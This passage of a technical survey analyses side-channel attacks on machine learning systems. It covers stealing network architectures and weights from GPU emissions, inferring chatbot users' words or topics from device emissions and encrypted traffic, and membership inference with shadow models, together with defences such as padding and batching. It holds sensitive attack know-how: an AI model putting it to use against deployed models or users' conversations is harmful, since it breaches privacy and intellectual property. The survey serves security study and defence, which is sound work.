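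Xiao and colleagues propose two countermeasures. The first is to jam the emissions with radio noise. A busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the computer reduced layer accuracy only from 97.1% to 88.4%, so a useful jammer would have to be considerably stronger. It would also disrupt Wi-Fi, because the emissions cover many of the same frequencies. The second is to run dummy networks on the GPU at the same time, so that their emissions mask those of the real one. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which this was effective, but it can slow the real network a great deal.

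### Layers missing from the profile

ModelSpy can recognise a new arrangement of layers, but only if its training data included the layers themselves and their settings. Xiao and colleagues say their attack would struggle, for example, to identify kernels with an even number of pixels on each side. GANRED, a cache attack described by Park and colleagues, has a similar limitation. It tries possible layers one at a time until the predicted trace matches the victim's, and it has trouble when the victim uses a setting outside its predefined list.

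All the methods for recovering architectures in Horváth and colleagues' 2024 survey assumed that the target had a common configuration. Most researchers considered only a few kernel sizes, for example, and assumed that the kernel moved across the image one or two pixels at a time. Horváth and colleagues think these assumptions are usually right. To see what happens when one is wrong, they tested the assumption that kernels are square.

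The amount of work in a convolutional layer depends on how many positions the kernel can take. If an image is w pixels wide and h high, and a kernel a pixels wide and b high moves one pixel at a time, then

positions = (w − a + 1)(h − b + 1)

and each position takes a × b multiplications. On an image 224 pixels square, a 2×2 kernel has 223 × 223 = 49,729 positions and needs 198,916 multiplications. A 1×4 kernel has 224 × 221 = 49,504 positions and needs 198,016. The totals differ by less than half a percent.

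When Horváth and colleagues ran a 1×4 and a 2×2 kernel on a programmable chip, the electromagnetic traces were hard to tell apart at first glance. An attacker who had profiled only square kernels could easily mistake the 1×4 kernel for the 2×2 one. That mistake could make everything else they inferred from the layer wrong, including the weights.

This particular error is avoidable, because the traces differed slightly in length. Horváth and colleagues also compared a 3×4 kernel with a 4×3 one on a 28×28-pixel image. Both have 650 positions and need 7,800 multiplications, yet their traces were distinguishable. An attacker who had profiled both shapes could have told them apart.

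A new type of layer that a company keeps secret is a more serious obstacle, because the attacker has no copy to run on their own hardware. A classifier like ModelSpy's always outputs one of the labels it was trained with, so it would mislabel the new layer as a familiar one. Ciphers don't cause this problem, because a key byte always has one of the same 256 values. The attacker might still learn something, since a new layer may consist largely of familiar operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Horváth and colleagues suggest breaking unfamiliar networks down into such components, but the attacker would still have to work out how they fit together.

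### What an attacker can do with an architecture

Knowing the architecture is not generally enough to reproduce a model. The reconstructed classifiers in Xiao and colleagues' experiment matched the originals because the researchers trained them on the original data, which an attacker would usually not have. Horváth and colleagues point out, however, that if the developer used a well-known network with its published weights, an attacker who recognises the architecture can download the same weights and use them as a substitute.

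Knowing the architecture also makes it easier to fool a model. An attacker can train a substitute, find small changes to an image that make the substitute misclassify it, and try the altered image on the victim model. Xiao and colleagues tested this on five image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When they used a combination of common architectures as the substitute, the altered images fooled the victim 31% of the time on average. With the architecture ModelSpy had recovered, the figure was 54%, close to the 56% for the victim's exact architecture.

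Recovering a model's weights requires more accurate knowledge of its architecture than building a substitute does. Horváth and colleagues explain that without the architecture, the attacker can't accurately predict the computation's intermediate values. A list of layers with 14 mistakes in every 100 may be good enough for a substitute, but it would need correcting before an attack on the weights could begin. Even when the architecture is known, attacks on the weights have progressed much more slowly. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, report that earlier physical attacks recovered only a small number of weights, usually from the first layers of small models.

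## Recovering weights from the emissions of edge GPUs

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was the first attack to recover a neural network's weights from the emissions of a GPU. Earlier attacks on GPUs had recovered only the architecture, and earlier attacks that recovered weights had targeted simpler chips. *BarraCUDA* targeted two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers for products such as cameras and drones. The attacker has the board, knows the network's architecture, and records the emissions while the board processes known inputs.

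The attack partly resembles the profiled attack on a cipher key, because it has two phases and uses a second, identical board. The attacker uses that board to find where and when the weights leak, but then recovers the weights by correlation analysis, without learning a template of the secret.

### How a running total exposes one weight at a time

A processor can't compute a long weighted sum in a single step. It multiplies one input by one weight, adds the product to a running total, and moves on to the next pair. If sⱼ is the total after j steps, then

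sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

Each new total overwrites the old one in a register, a small storage location inside the processor, and the power this takes depends on how many bits change.

In the example from the first section, the inputs are 2, 1 and 3 and the weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.2, so the running total goes from 1 to 0 to 0.6. The attacker knows the inputs, so the first weight is the only unknown in the first total. They try every possible value for it, predict how many bits would change in each recorded run, and keep the value whose predictions correlate best with the traces. Once they know that the first weight is 0.5, they can calculate the first total in every run. The second weight is then the only unknown in the second total, and they find it the same way.

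Recovering weights one at a time reduces the number of guesses, just as attacking a cipher key one byte at a time does. Horvath and colleagues considered every 16-bit number between −5 and 5, or 35,330 candidates per weight. Recovering three weights this way means testing about 106,000 candidates. If the chip leaked only the finished sum, the attacker would have to guess all three together, from about 44 trillion combinations.

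The first weight in each sum can be hard to recover. Computers store a 16-bit floating-point number as a string of digits and an exponent, and doubling the number changes only the exponent. Since the running total starts at zero, a candidate twice as large as the true weight gives a first total with the same digits. Qaiss and colleagues compared the true first weight with the closest candidate of this kind. In at least 98% of cases, the predicted number of 1 bits differed by at most one, which measurement noise can easily hide. Later weights are easier to recover because adding the product to an existing total usually changes the digits as well.

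### What the second board is for

The attacker also has to know which part of the trace to use, because a trace of one layer can have several hundred thousand points and any given weight affects only a few of them. The order in which the software adds the products matters too. Nvidia's source code wasn't available to the researchers, so they worked out the order from the machine code.

They then located each weight with a statistical test. The attacker records traces from two sets of runs on a board they control. The weight keeps the same value in one set and takes a new random value on each run in the other, while everything else stays the same. Where the two sets of traces differ, the board is probably handling something that depends on that weight. About 30,000 traces were enough to find the first weight.

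The attacker needs their own board for this because they have to change the weights, much as an attacker profiling a cipher sets the key. But the test gives them only a position in the trace. It doesn't show how the trace for a weight of 0.5 differs from the trace for a weight of 0.2, so they have nothing like the 256 templates for an AES table entry. To recover the value, they apply correlation analysis at the same position in the victim's traces, with the usual assumption that emissions depend on how many bits change.

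A template attack requires a profiling device. Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker without a second board could still search through the possible intermediate values until one correlated with the traces. They consider this feasible but didn't try it because it would take a long time.

Using the second board only as a guide should also make differences between boards less of a problem, because a constant offset that can ruin a template has no effect on a correlation. The timing still has to match, which was already difficult on a single board. A GPU's scheduling varies and its clock is unsteady, so the same operation happens at slightly different times in each run. Aligning the traces took a day or more of computing.

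### Days of recording and minutes per weight

The model in the main experiments was a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of parameters (weights and biases).

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit fractions | 8-bit whole numbers |
| Recording | 10 days | 1 day |
| Lining up the traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
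| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Layers reached | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

The attacker makes the recordings once but must repeat the computation for every weight, so the computing soon takes longer than the recording. At six minutes of computing per parameter, one machine would need about 40 days to recover 9,564 parameters.

On the Orin Nano, the attack stopped after one layer because the chip multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds all four products to the total in one step. The images in this experiment had only one colour channel, so in the first layer just one of the four products contained a weight. In later layers all four do, and the attacker has to guess four weights together, which raises the number of candidates from 256 to about 4.3 billion. In a first layer, an attacker who chooses the inputs can set three of the four to zero.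 For later layers, Horvath and colleagues suggest choosing inputs that lead the network to produce zeros in the right places, or keeping only the runs in which this happens by chance. The second option takes many more traces, and they leave open whether the first would work in practice.

Horvath and colleagues concluded that extracting a full model was beyond their computing resources, though probably not beyond those of a rich company or a state. They also expected that deeper layers would not need more traces, but later work contradicts this.

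### Tensor Cores and an antenna one metre away

BarraCUDA attacked a GPU's general-purpose cores. Large models mostly use Tensor Cores, units inside newer GPUs that multiply whole tables of numbers at once. They are harder to attack because so many calculations happen together. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, recovered weights from them for the first time, again on a Jetson Orin Nano. (Peter Horvath is the first-named author of both papers and of the 2024 survey, so much of the evidence on GPU weights comes from one circle of researchers.)

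The main improvement was a better prediction of power use. BarraCUDA predicted the bits that would change in one calculation and treated the others as noise. In the Kraken experiment, the hardware multiplied each weight by 16 different inputs at the same moment. The attacker knows all 16 inputs, so they can predict the total:

P = H(s₁ ⊕ s₁′) + H(s₂ ⊕ s₂′) + … + H(s₁₆ ⊕ s₁₆′)

Here H counts the 1 bits, as in the attack on ciphers, and each pair s and s′ is the old and new contents of one register. In the simplest case, where the 16 terms vary independently and by the same amount, predicting one term gives only a quarter of the correlation that predicting the sum gives. The number of traces an attacker needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so predicting one term would take about 16 times as many traces as predicting the sum.

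A network also uses the same weight at several moments, for instance as a kernel slides across an image. Horvath and colleagues combined the leakage from two or three such moments. In one of their examples, the correct value ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

Kraken recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of traces as both 300,000 and 100,000, and compares this with millions for BarraCUDA. That comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because BarraCUDA needed millions for 16-bit weights on the older board but an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano. Kraken's result is still an advance, because the Tensor Cores do more in parallel and the chip was running faster. However, the attacker had to choose the inputs so that only one weight at a time affected each result.

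The second part of *Kraken* is exploratory. Horvath and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and placed an antenna 100 cm away with a sheet of glass in between. They could see how many tokens the model generated. A statistical test at a shorter distance showed that the emissions depended on individual weights.

They then tried to recover three weights, one from each of three tables in the first layer. On this card, eight weights contribute to each result the attacker can observe. They assumed the attacker already knew the first seven and searched for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first in one table. In the other two it had ranks of 4 and 11, where 0 is the top. A random guess would have an average rank of about 2,550, so the emissions clearly carried information about the weights.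 But the attack identified only one weight, and it didn't recover the seven that were assumed known in each case.

Horvath and colleagues estimate that without those seven, the attacker would face up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, or about 18 trillion, for each weight. Even that estimate assumes the attacker can hold the other seven products constant while varying the eighth. A language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, so its users can't choose the inputs that freely. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the leakage at this distance is not yet practical.

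The antenna attack on architectures worked from six metres away, partly because it could use the signal from the GPU's memory traffic. Kraken needs the data-dependent signal from the processing cores' clock, and Horvath and colleagues found this signal much weaker than the one from the memory.

### When one mistake affects the next weight

In the AES attack, a wrong guess for the first key byte doesn't affect the second, because the chip combines each key byte with a message byte that the attacker knows. But if the attacker gets the first weight of a model wrong, they miscalculate the running total in every run and base their predictions for the second weight on that wrong total. Errors also carry over between layers, because the attacker has to use the recovered first layer to calculate the inputs of the second.

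Horváth and colleagues examined this problem in their 2024 survey. In MobileNet, a compact image classifier, each value in the second layer depends on 27 kernels in the first. If each kernel contributes an independent error with variance σ², the combined error has variance 27σ² and is typically about five times as large as the error from a single kernel.

To simulate the effect on a finished copy, they also added random errors to the weights of several trained image classifiers and measured how well the networks still worked. MobileNet kept its accuracy above 77.8% only if the correlation between the altered and original weights was higher than 0.9994. The best extraction accuracy in earlier work was 99.75%, and that 0.25% error is about four times the 0.06% that MobileNet tolerates.

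MobileNet was unusually sensitive. DenseNet-121 has 121 layers to MobileNet's 27, yet it needed only 99.7% to stay above 80% accuracy, and the best existing attack would just reach that 99.7%. Deeper networks were more fragile than shallower ones in the same family, but design mattered more than depth when comparing different families.

The random errors in these simulations may not resemble the errors a real attack makes. Qaiss and colleagues, whose team includes three of BarraCUDA's authors, simulated the whole attack instead. They recovered the weights of trained networks one by one and carried every mistake forward. They gave the attacker noise-free recordings to find out which difficulties come from the networks themselves.

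Small errors often disappeared. Where the activation function replaces negative numbers with zero, a slightly wrong negative number still becomes zero. Rounding removes other errors. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the running totals were identical to the originals within a few steps.

An attacker who only wants a working copy does not need exact weights. With 5,000 perfect traces, the team copied an eight-layer image classifier closely enough to match its accuracy of 84.45%. Even 150,000 traces did not give them every weight exactly, whereas a simulated attack on AES under the same conditions recovers the whole key with fewer than ten traces.

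### Why a perfect recording is still not enough

Part of the gap comes from rounding, which helps the copy work but hides the exact weights. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the running total is 8 and the attacker compares a candidate that would add 0.0100 with one that would add 0.0110, both totals round to 8.0078, so the candidates leave identical traces in that run. The total tends to grow as the sum proceeds, so this happens more often for later weights. In AES, the lookup table keeps such close candidates distinguishable.

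The other difficulty is that data become less varied as they pass through a network. An image classifier is supposed to discard most of what distinguishes one picture of a cat from another. Correlation analysis depends on variation, so deeper layers need more traces. In VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier, 500 perfect traces were enough for an approximate copy of the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. The BarraCUDA team had expected the opposite. For ResNet-18, with 21 layers to extract, the attack failed even with 200,000 traces, and the computation cost more than $5,000.

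In extreme cases, an input is zero in every run and the attacker can learn nothing about its weight. Such a weight doesn't affect the network's answers either, so the attacker may not need it. A wrong sign is more serious. When all the inputs are positive or zero, a weight and its negative are very hard to tell apart. In the last layer, a wrong sign can make the copy consistently fail on one class of images, which shows the attacker where to look. A few labelled images are enough to find and fix the error. This check is much rougher than encrypting a known message with a recovered key, because it gives little evidence of whether the individual weights are right.

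Qaiss and colleagues also estimated how well the attack would work with realistic noise. They first reproduced the conditions of the BarraCUDA experiments, in which the model had random weights and the attack used the true values of all earlier weights at each step. With noise set to match BarraCUDA's results, the simulated attack recovered about 86% of first-layer weights and 76% of second-layer weights exactly.

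Then they switched to a trained model, gave it ordinary images, and had the attack use its own earlier results. The figures fell to 33.9% and 1.74%. This simulation changed several things at once, so the drop doesn't measure error propagation alone. But a real attacker would face trained weights without outside help, and under those conditions the attack breaks down within two layers.

### A million weights, a billion weights

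Even without these problems, recovering a million weights in sequence at five minutes each would take one machine about 9.5 years of computing time. A billion weights would take about 9,500 years, and Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion would take about 27 million years.

An attacker can recover different kernels in the same layer in parallel, since they don't depend on each other. With 10,000 machines, a billion weights would take just under a year. However, the attacker has to recover the layers in order, and the estimate assumes that a weight in the fortieth layer takes no more traces than one in the first. If deeper layers need many more traces, as the simulations suggest, the attack would take far longer.

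In a post on Computer Architecture Today, Rakin says he thinks recovering all the weights is too ambitious even for a smaller vision model, and suggests that researchers look for coarse facts instead, such as how many weights are zero. He argues that as engineers add more shortcuts to make models run faster, it should become easier to detect which shortcut a chip is using.

*Kraken* offers a different way round the problem. Many developers don't train a model from scratch. They take one with published weights and adapt it to their own purpose, often with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a table of weights W unchanged and trains two much smaller tables, B and A, so that the adapted model uses

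W′ = W + BA

Anyone can download W, so Horvath and colleagues argue that the thief only needs to recover the small addition. A table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns has about 4.2 million weights, which would take 40 years to recover at five minutes each. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain 32,768 weights in total, which would take about 114 days.

The two positions are mostly compatible, since Rakin is writing about whole models and Horvath and colleagues about a small part of one. Horvath and colleagues accept that stealing a proprietary model would require recovering all of it. But the Kraken experiments did not test the LoRA argument, since they targeted ordinary weights and recovered no LoRA tables. A developer can also add BA to W before installing the model, so that the device never handles the small tables separately.

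### Two attacks that need no probe

Software running on the same machine can also observe a model's arithmetic. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) obtained one of Rakin's coarse facts this way. They studied AMX, a unit in recent Intel server processors that multiplies tables of numbers. AMX works faster when many of the numbers are zero. A thousand multiplications took about 54,000 clock cycles when none of the numbers were zero and about 39,000 when all of them were.

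An ordinary user of the server can send inputs to the model and time its responses. Changing an input slightly affects the response time unless the weight it is multiplied by is zero, since the product is then always zero. An attacker can detect this small effect by repeating the measurement. Dizani and colleagues used this to identify which of 64 weights in a single-layer network were zero. They classified 60% of the weights correctly after five minutes and all of them after 50 minutes, but they didn't learn the values of the nonzero weights.

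Even coarse facts about the weights can take a long time to recover. At that speed, finding the zeros among a million weights would take about a year and a half. An attacker who only wanted to know roughly what share of the weights were zero might need much less time, though Dizani and colleagues didn't test this.

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) recovered actual weight values from a small network inside an Intel SGX enclave. The attacker controls the operating system and can use it to interrupt the enclave after every instruction and see which region of memory the enclave is using, which produces a trace with no noise.

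The attack exploits the exponential function, which many activation functions use. To save time, software libraries calculate it by different methods depending on the size of the number, and the trace shows which method the program used. The attacker varies an input until the program switches methods. At that point, the neuron's weighted sum must equal the known threshold for the switch. For example, if the threshold is 10 and a neuron with one input and no bias reaches it when the input is 4, the weight is 2.5. With more inputs, the attacker collects one such equation for each unknown and solves them together.

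The test network estimated medical insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer had 100 neurons, each with 11 weights and a bias, or 1,200 parameters in all. Spielman and colleagues recovered every parameter, with an average error of less than 1% after about 20 queries per parameter, or roughly 24,000 in total. A few estimates were still poor at that stage. The worst was off by 4.5, but further queries reduced this error to about 0.15.

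Deeper layers were again the obstacle, even without noise. The attacker can feed any number into the first layer, but the second layer receives only the first layer's outputs. With some activation functions, those outputs are always between 0 and 1, which may never be enough to trigger a switch. In a second, smaller network, the researchers obtained plenty of equations for the second layer but couldn't determine the signs they needed to solve them.

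## Recovering user text from a device's emissions and from encrypted traffic

The attackers who targeted a model's weights already knew its inputs. An eavesdropper on a chatbot conversation instead wants the text passing through the model, and the model itself is often public. Two recent attacks use profiling to recover that text, or at least its subject, one from the electromagnetic emissions of a small computer and the other from encrypted internet traffic. Neither recovers weights, and neither recovers training data except in the unlikely case that the model is reciting memorised training text to the user.

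### Why the final layer depends on the next word

Alhalawani and colleagues ran LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct on a Raspberry Pi 5 and recorded the chip's activity during the final layer, which multiplies the hidden state h by a table of weights W to compute a logit for every token. Because the weights are fixed, any change in that activity, apart from noise, comes from h, which largely determines the next token.

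Suppose the hidden state h had only two numbers and the vocabulary only two words. The weights for "cancer" are 1 and 0, and the weights for "holiday" are 0 and 1. If h is (3, 1), the logits are 3 and 1, and the model outputs "cancer" about 88% of the time. If h is (1, 3), it outputs "holiday" just as often. The chip uses the same four weights in both cases, but it multiplies them by different numbers, so it switches different bits.

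In the real model, this step lasts about 22 milliseconds, thousands of times longer than an AES table lookup. Each of the 2,048 numbers in h is used in 128,256 multiplications in this step. When the researchers hid parts of the recordings from their classifier, its accuracy fell most if the hidden part was the middle of the step, while the chip was doing those multiplications.

All this matters because the eavesdropper gets only one recording of each token, as in the template attack on RC4.

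### Choosing among 50 words

The team made 120,750 recordings of the Raspberry Pi generating 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". They trained a neural network on most of the recordings and tested it on others. From a single new recording, it identified the word correctly 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing.

The network received spectrograms, which are pictures of how the strength of each frequency changes over time, and it had already learned to recognise ordinary photographs. Networks that received the raw recordings instead were right only 5% to 7% of the time. In a smaller trial with 30 words, the best network with earlier training on photographs was right 98% of the time, compared with 24% for the best one without it.

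Like ModelSpy, this classifier always outputs a label it was trained on, so it mislabels any other word. Its confidence was often as high for medical words outside the list as for words on it. The eavesdropper would get the word wrong but might still correctly conclude that the conversation was about health.

### Estimating the hidden state

The second attack tries to get around the fixed list. A network estimates all 2,048 numbers of the hidden state from the recording, and the attacker multiplies this estimate by W, which anyone can download. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens the attacker never profiled.

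On new recordings of the 50 profiled words, the correct token ranked first among all 128,256 tokens in 94.3% of cases. This result is less general than it looks, because the researchers used the same prompt wording throughout. Each word therefore always produced the same hidden state, and the network trained on only 50 of them. It could do well just by telling those 50 apart.

The 25 words that the team left out of training are a better test of the method. With the best training method, the right token was among the top 100 in 67% of cases, and its median rank was 54. A random ranking would give a median of about 64,000, so the emissions clearly carry information about words the attacker has never profiled. But the right token was practically never among the top five, so the attacker learns a rough area of meaning rather than the exact word. For "clinic", one version of the attack suggested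 related words such as "doctor" and "patient".

The two attacks also need different amounts of profiling. The table gives the share of profiled words that each ranked first.

| Recordings per word | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 50 words | 66.1% | 89.0% | 93.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| Ranking the whole vocabulary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 89.9% | 94.3% |

A few hundred recordings per word are enough for a short list of words. Recording every token in the vocabulary 500 times would take about 64 million recordings, so an attacker who wants to read arbitrary text needs the attack to work better on unseen words.

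### Recovering the prompt

The hidden state depends on the whole prompt as well as on the next token, so Alhalawani and colleagues trained a second language model to reconstruct prompts from hidden states. This training needed no recordings of emissions, because they ran about 2.6 million prompts through the public model in software and saved the hidden states. When they gave the second model hidden states estimated from emissions, the reconstructed prompt contained the right keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. Some errors were close to the right word, such as "influen" for "influenza", but in another case "sadness" became "sleep".

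However, every test prompt was the same request to repeat a short phrase, with only the keyword changed. The second model's training data didn't include that exact wording, but it did include 136,000 prompts made from other fill-in-the-blank phrasings. The experiment is good evidence that the attack can recover a keyword, but much weaker evidence that it can recover an ordinary question to a chatbot.

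In a real conversation, the same word can follow almost any text, so the profile has to work when the context changes. Alhalawani and colleagues compared 849 hidden states from 50 words and 17 prompt wordings, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two states point in the same direction. The average was 0.82 for the same word after different prompts, 0.71 for different words after the same prompt, and 0.60 when both differed. The word therefore affects the hidden state somewhat more than the prompt does. These figures describe the hidden states, not the emissions, and the team reports no test in which a profile recorded with one prompt identified words from the emissions after another.

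They also don't report using a second board. They describe an attacker who profiles a reference device and then records the victim's, but they randomly split one collection of recordings into training and test sets. They therefore didn't test portability, which caused so much trouble in the attacks on ciphers.

The laboratory set-up also made the attack easier. The researchers modified the software to send an electrical signal when the final layer started, which let them line up the recordings. They fixed the processor's speed and scripted every reply so that the keyword was always the second of two tokens. They expect that an attacker could instead find the final layer by its pattern, and could handle changing conditions by profiling over several sessions. Broader profiles have helped in attacks on ciphers, but nobody has shown that they help in the Raspberry Pi attack. GPUs would probably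 be harder to attack than the Raspberry Pi.

### What encrypted packets give away

An eavesdropper on a network doesn't need to get near the device. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the content of a message but does little to hide its length:

encrypted size = original size + constant

If a chatbot sends each token separately, anyone watching the encrypted connection can subtract the constant overhead from each packet's size to get the length of every token. For example, the tokens "The", " patient", " has" and " asthma" have lengths 3, 8, 4 and 7, counting the spaces. Many sentences fit that pattern, but an observer can use it to rule out most others.

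In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained language models to guess a chatbot's answers from the lengths of its tokens. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for its customers, responded by padding each message with text of random length. Other services were already batching several tokens into each packet, probably to reduce the number of messages. Batching also hides the lengths of individual tokens.

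The attack in *Whisper Leak* is meant only to detect whether a conversation is about one chosen topic, so it can use the overall pattern of packet sizes and times and doesn't need the length of each token. McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as the topic and wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models and mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained the classifiers on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20.

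The researchers scored the classifiers by precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. Their summary score is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

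### How realistic the test was

An internet provider looking for a rare topic needs an extremely low rate of false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, and a classifier catches 20% of these while wrongly flagging one in 5,000 of the rest. Among 50,000 conversations, five would be on the topic. The classifier would flag one of these and about ten others, so only about 9% of the flagged conversations would be about money laundering.

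At this ratio of 10,000 to 1, *Whisper Leak* projects 100% precision for 17 models when the classifier catches 20% of the conversations on the topic. But these projections depend heavily on a few test results. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to catch half of the conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations would explain the drop. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000 would probably make no mistakes in a test of that size. McDonald and Bar Or themselves recommend reading these figures conservatively.

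The unrelated questions were also very different from the target, covering topics like rainbows, love and coding courses, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier would separate questions about money laundering from questions about tax evasion. Every conversation had only one question and one answer. Longer conversations might help the attacker by providing more traffic, and in an extended test on one model, the classifiers kept improving as the researchers added training data. Ordinary network noise would make the attack harder.

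A later study suggests that similar subjects are indeed harder to tell apart. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models, using 60 prompts in six categories. From the traffic of the answer alone, their classifiers put new prompts in the right category 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They most often confused programming with mathematics, because both tend to produce step-by-step answers. A separate classifier identified the model correctly 97.7% of the time. But the team ran all the models on their own server and didn't test the padding that commercial providers now use.

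### Padding, batching and their limits

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some others declined, and several never replied. When the researchers published the attack in November, iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used it against real users.

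OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each streamed message, as Cloudflare had done. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, its padding is on by default, but developers can turn it off to save bandwidth. *Whisper Leak* also tests two alternatives, batching and injecting fake packets. The table gives the summary score for GPT-4o mini, for which the defences were less effective than for most models.

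| Defence | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding (Microsoft's service) | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens (OpenAI's service) | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake packets (OpenAI's service) | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These reductions look small, yet Microsoft's blog post on *Whisper Leak* describes the remaining risk on its own service as no longer practical. That is probably right for rare topics. In an earlier set of recordings, the same Microsoft-hosted model scored 93.4% without padding, and the projected precision at 10,000 to 1 was only 2.3% when the classifier had to catch a tenth of the conversations on the topic. An eavesdropper watching one person they already suspect has much better odds, and a score of 93% could still be useful to them.

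In simulations, batching tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. But Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about four tokens at a time, and the classifiers still scored 99% on them. Larger batches hide more but make the text appear in bursts, which users dislike. Fake packets keep the text flowing but double or triple the traffic.

A fix by the model's developer doesn't necessarily protect people who use the model through another company's app. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and found full defences in only one. It also tested an attack meant to recover whole conversations from medical and legal apps. The attacker uses the app as an ordinary customer, records their own conversations and the resulting traffic, and has a language model write text that resembles those conversations and fits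 the victim's traffic. The paper reports recovering about 70% of the information on average, but it set a fairly low bar for a successful recovery, requiring only 50% similarity in meaning to the original.

Later researchers disagree somewhat about how much of this still works. *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes the 2024 attack on token lengths as ineffective against current padding and batching. It goes too far in arguing that attacks like *Whisper Leak* depend directly on whether the user's prompt was in the training data, because McDonald and Bar Or tested their classifiers on held-out prompts, as did Pouryousef and colleagues. The attacker does have to choose the topics or categories in advance.

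### Why the attacker can profile a public model

Access to a faithful copy is the hardest condition to meet when the weights are secret, and both the Raspberry Pi attack and the traffic attacks satisfy it. Anyone can download LLaMA and buy the same small computer. With a commercial chatbot, the attacker can open an account and profile the service itself, so they don't need a copy. Labels are also easy to get, because the attacker writes the prompts and reads the answers, and so knows exactly which text produced each recording. They can make as many recordings as they have time and money for.

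The secret is also small, one token at a time in the first case and a yes or no about a topic in the second. Profiling a public model can reveal the text passing through it because the weights are either known or, for a commercial service, the same for the attacker and the victim. The traffic attacks don't require the attacker to learn any of the weights.

An attacker recovering user text lacks two advantages of an attacker targeting a cipher. The user may type a sentence only once, so the attacker can't count on repeated measurements and also has no easy way to check the answer. The attacker cannot confirm from the traffic that a flagged conversation was about money laundering, so false alarms remain mixed in with the correct results.

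The profile can also go out of date. When Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions around the prompts, their accuracy at identifying the model fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. They also tried to identify the tasks that teams of AI agents were working on. A profile recorded with one way of organising the team was right 83% of the time when the team was organised the same way, but 52% of the time when it was organised differently. *Detecting Shadow AI* lists the need to train a separate classifier for each provider among the main burdens of traffic analysis. A provider can add to that work by changing its model or its padding, but an attacker can record new examples through an ordinary account as long as the service is sold to the public.

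## Testing whether a record was in the training data with shadow models

To build a profile, an attacker needs examples of every value the secret can take. If the secret is whether a particular record was in a model's training data, they need some models trained with the record and some trained without it. They usually have to train these stand-ins, called shadow models, themselves. A second copy of the target model helps little because both copies had the same training.

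Membership inference mostly uses the model's outputs, although researchers have also tried it with power measurements. It can work because training adjusts the weights to fit the training examples, so a model's predictions tend to be slightly more confident for a record it was trained on than for a similar record it wasn't.

### Shadow models from the same factory

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for classifiers. The attacker trains several shadow models on data similar to the target's and tracks which records went into each one. The attacker then queries every shadow model with records it was trained on and records it wasn't, labels the outputs "in" or "out", and trains an attack model to tell the two apart. In the attack phase, the attacker queries the target with the record and passes the output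 to the attack model.

Some of the targets were models that Google and Amazon built automatically from data their customers uploaded. The companies didn't reveal the architecture or training method, but the attacker didn't need to know either. The attacker could upload their own data to the same service and get shadow models made in the same way, much as someone attacking a cipher buys another chip from the same factory.

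For models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. It was still 90% on Google's service when the shadow models were trained only on artificial data. Accuracy was over 70% against a Google model trained on records of Texas hospital stays.

Many of the target models in these experiments were badly overfitted. One image classifier got only 20% of new pictures right, so it responded very differently to new pictures than to those it was trained on. An attacker hardly needs a profile for such a model. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) nearly matched the accuracy of the shadow-model attack with a simple rule that calls a record a member if the model's loss on it (how far the answer is from the correct one) is low enough. *ML-Leaks* (2018) kept the shadow approach but used one shadow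 model instead of many.

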